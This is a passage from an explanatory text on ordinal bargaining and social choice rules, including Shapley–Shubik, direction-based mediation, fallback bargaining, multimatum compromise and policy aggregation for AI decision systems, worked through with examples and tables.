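The proof works because we can stretch Ana's scale in any way and adjust Ben's to compensate. Suppose Cleo joins them and all three utilities equal their shares. We would then have to adjust Ben's and Cleo's scales to offset the change in Ana's, however those two split the rest. No adjustment does this, so the argument against an ordinal rule fails with three people.

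Shapley found a rule for three people, usually called the Shapley–Shubik rule because it first appeared in a 1982 book by Martin Shubik. It works as follows:

1. Start from the disagreement point. Find one number for each person such that any two people can just reach their numbers if the third gets their disagreement utility.
2. Treat these three numbers as the new starting point and repeat.
3. Continue until the numbers settle on an efficient outcome.

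In the first round for Ana, Ben and Cleo, any two numbers must sum to 1, so each is ½. In the next round, one person gets ½ and the other two share what remains, so each number is ¼. Further rounds give ⅜, then 5/16, and the numbers approach ⅓. Every round depends only on which combinations are efficient, and changes of scale don't affect that. With only two people, the first round leads to the ideal point and the second leads back to the disagreement point, so the process never converges.

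Kıbrıs (2004), in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*, points out that the Shapley–Shubik rule divides any single good equally among three people. Even Cleo, who gets 99% of her possible utility from the first 1% of the time, would receive a third. Kıbrıs proves that no ordinally invariant rule can meet all of Nash's other conditions. The Shapley–Shubik rule is the only ordinally invariant rule that meets them all if we weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives to apply only when the combinations found in the construction remain available. *Egalitarianism in ordinal bargaining* shows that it is also the only symmetric, efficient ordinal rule that satisfies a monotonicity condition.

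With four or more people, several sets of numbers can fit the first step. Safra and Samet handle this by taking each person's lowest number when the starting point is below the efficient outcomes, and their highest when it is above.

To use these rules for anything more complicated than a single good, a mediator has to learn which outcomes each person finds equally good, across the whole range. The mediator can do this without asking about gambles, but has to ask many questions. With only Ana and Ben, the mediator needs information that the plot of utilities leaves out but the outcomes themselves can provide.

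### Asking which way people want to move

Gupta and colleagues propose a method for outcomes that can vary continuously, such as shares of time or settings of a system. The mediator knows each person's favourite outcome. At any proposed outcome, each person also says in which direction they would most like to move. The mediator pulls the proposal in each person's direction, with a strength equal to its distance from that person's favourite, and repeats this until the pulls cancel. In symbols,

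xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + αₖ · Σᵢ ‖xₖ − xᵢ*‖ · dᵢ(xₖ),

where xₖ is the current proposal, xᵢ* is person i's favourite, dᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in their preferred direction, and αₖ sets the size of the step.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the method with two parties who choose a number x between 0 and 1. Their costs are x² and (x − 1)², and each has a cost of 1 if they don't agree. By symmetry, both the Nash and KS solutions are x = ½. Now square the first party's cost, which preserves its ranking:

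| | Costs x² and (x − 1)² | Costs x⁴ and (x − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.5 | 0.596 |
| KS | 0.5 | 0.618 |
| Direction-based method | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first party still pulls the proposal towards 0 with strength x, and the second pulls it towards 1 with strength 1 − x, so the pulls cancel at ½. If both pulls had the same strength regardless of distance, they would cancel everywhere and the proposal would never move.

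This example also proves that no method can find the Nash or KS solution in every case from directions alone, because the two columns have the same answers but different solutions.

Gupta and colleagues prove that wherever their method stops, no small change would improve things for everyone. The result is fully efficient if the costs are smooth and strictly convex. Under somewhat stronger conditions, and with steps that shrink at a suitable rate, the method always converges. It treats everyone alike, and its result stays the same under any distortion that preserves people's rankings.

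The method does account for how a person trades one feature of an outcome against another. Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing the style of the system's reports. Ana wants them short and plain (0 on both features), and Ben wants them long and technical (1 on both). Ana gives length four times the weight of technicality, and Ben does the reverse. The method then sets length at 0.2 and technicality at 0.8, so each gets most of what they care about. Averaging their favourites would have set both features at 0.5.

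However, the method uses distance in place of intensity, and distance depends on how the mediator describes the outcomes. If length runs from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the method chooses reports of half the maximum length and a technicality of 0.94, which is better for Ben on both features. The mediator no longer needs a common scale for people's utilities but does need one for the features.

The method's result also doesn't depend on what happens without an agreement. If Ana could keep 60% of the system's time without one, the method would still give her half, so she would refuse. The Nash solution gives her 80% if each person values all hours equally.

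The result also depends on each person's favourite. If the licence again caps Ana's share at 60%, her favourite moves from 1 to 0.6 and her share falls from 50% to 30%, less than the 37.5% she gets under KS. Gupta and colleagues prove that the method satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives when it has only one stopping point, but they assume that efficient outcomes never lie at the edge of the available range, which excludes a cap like this one. Ana could also pull the result towards her by claiming a more extreme favourite than her real one.

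People may find it hard to name a direction when an outcome has many features. The mediator can estimate the direction by asking whether they prefer a slightly different proposal to the current one. Gupta and colleagues tested this with simulated investors who had to agree on a shared portfolio of 5 to 50 stocks. The results improved with more comparisons and got worse with more stocks, but even a few comparisons usually brought the portfolio closer to the one that exact directions would have given. The program ran for up to 1,000 steps, so even with one comparison per step, each investor might have to answer 1,000 questions, which is feasible for an AI agent but too many for Ana.

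### Conceding together

*Fallback bargaining* needs only each person's ranking of a finite list of options. Each person first accepts only their favourite, then their top two, then their top three, and so on until some option is acceptable to everyone. *Choice via Dual Ownership* (2026) gives an equivalent description, in which the rule picks the option whose worst rank from anyone is best, or both options if there is a tie.

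In the four-option example from the discussion of measurement errors, plan 1 gives Ana and Ben each half of their largest possible gain, and plan 2 gives Ana 90% of hers and Ben 25% of his.

| Rank | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana's project | Ben's project |
| 2 | Plan 2 | Plan 1 |
| 3 | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
| 4 | Ben's project | Ana's project |

Ana's and Ben's top two options don't overlap, but their top three both include plans 1 and 2, so the rule ends in a tie. It would still be a tie if plan 2 gave Ben 49%, even though plan 1 would then give Ana 40 percentage points less gain than plan 2 and Ben only one point more. A rough sign of how strongly each person prefers one plan, such as how quickly they chose between the two, might be enough to break the tie.

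The result can also depend on which options are listed. Suppose someone adds a copy of plan 2 that is slightly worse for both people. Ana ranks the copy just above plan 1, which moves plan 1 down to fourth place for her. Plan 2 keeps its ranks of second and third, so it now wins. The mediator could remove options that are worse for everyone, but a copy that is slightly better for Ana and slightly worse for Ben has the same effect.

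The basic rule can pick an option that someone likes less than no agreement. A variant rules this out. *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences* (2018) presents a negotiation procedure that gives almost exactly the same results as this variant when both sides play strategically.

### Counting when there are infinitely many outcomes

Ranks have no obvious meaning when Ana and Ben can choose any share of the time. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "multimatum"*, instead use the fraction of all outcomes that a person likes no better than the proposed one. Their compromise makes the lower of the two fractions as high as possible. When Ana and Ben are dividing time, that compromise is an equal split, whatever the shape of their utility curves.

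They also describe a procedure that reaches this compromise without asking anyone about their preferences. Ana offers a set of divisions. Ben either picks a division from it or replies with a set at least as large, from which Ana must pick. If she offers every division that gives her at least half, Ben picks the equal split, since any set as large as hers would let her get at least half. If she offers only divisions that give her 60% or more, he can reply with the divisions that give her 40% or less. The mediator only has to measure the sets, but Ana has to predict how Ben will respond.

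The result depends on how the mediator measures the options. Suppose Ana wants the shortest wait per task and Ben wants the longest, because it is cheapest. If the mediator measures the contracts by wait, from 2 to 10 minutes, the compromise is the midpoint, 6 minutes. If the mediator measures the same contracts by speed, from 30 tasks an hour down to 6, the midpoint is 18 tasks an hour, or a wait of 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The result of the direction-based method would shift in the same way. Echenique and Núñez prove that a suitable choice of measure can justify any efficient outcome that is neither person's favourite.

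In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) apply the idea to AI systems that make long sequences of decisions. A policy specifies what the system does in each situation, and they describe it by how often the system would face each situation and take each action there. The possible lists of these frequencies form a many-sided solid. A policy's rank for Ana is the share of the solid's volume filled by policies she likes no better than that one.

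Some policy ranks above at least 1/e (about 37%) of all policies for everyone, however many people there are. The solid's centre of mass is such a policy, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. But the centre doesn't depend on what people want, so Alamdari and colleagues search for a policy that makes this share as large as possible for everyone at once. They try a share, calculate how much reward each person needs to reach it, check whether any policy gives everyone that much, and adjust the share accordingly.

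This method requires more than a ranking of outcomes. Suppose Ana values her own project at 1, a joint project at u and Ben's project at 0, and the policies are lotteries over the three. The lotteries form a triangle, and those she ranks below the joint project fill a share u of its area. Her ranking of all lotteries therefore contains her vNM utility. If Ben values the joint project at 0.5, the method gives it an 85% chance when u is 0.9 and a 95% chance when u is 0.6, with the remaining probability on Ben's project, even though Ana ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases.

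Distorting Ana's total reward from each policy doesn't affect the result, because it preserves her ranking of policies, but squaring her utility for each outcome does, since 0.9 becomes 0.81. Adding an option can also change the result. When u is 0.9, letting the system sit idle as well, which is worth nothing to either person, would lower the joint project's chance from 85% to 81%.

Alamdari and colleagues tested several rules on a simulated system that inspects five warehouses for people who care about different ones. These are the average results for ten people, with each person's reward scaled from 0 for their worst policy to 1 for their best:

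| Rule | Inequality (Gini index) | Geometric mean of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Highest share for everyone | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| Highest sum of shares (Borda) | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Highest sum of rewards | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Best result for the worst-off person | 0.21 | 0.47 |

The two rules based on volume did better on both measures. But Alamdari and colleagues multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor, which put the two rules that compare rewards directly at a disadvantage. They didn't test a rule that maximizes the Nash product, which, like the rules based on volume, isn't affected by such factors.

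### What the methods ask and what they leave out

| Method | What people provide | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | Which outcomes they find equally good | All differences in intensity, including attitudes to risk |
| Direction-based | Their favourite and a direction at each step | How much a move would benefit them, and what they get without an agreement |
| Fallback | A ranking | The gaps between neighbouring options |
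| Multimatum | Choices from sets | How much better one outcome is than another |
| Share of policies | Utilities, except for the zero and unit | How much reward it takes to rise in rank |

The direction-based method and the multimatum both split Ana and Ben's time equally. The Nash solution does too if Ana and Ben each report the exponents that serve them best.

Whether an interview would improve on the equal split depends on how much Ana's utility curve bends. Suppose Ben's exponent is 1. If Ana's is 0.93, the equal split falls about 0.1% short of the highest Nash product, while a split based on an interview that wrongly puts her exponent at 0.70 falls about 2% short. If her exponent is 0.5, the equal split falls 8% short, while random error in a single interview typically causes a shortfall of less than 2%. If her exponent is 0.1, she gets most of her possible utility from a few hours,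 and the equal split falls 35% short.
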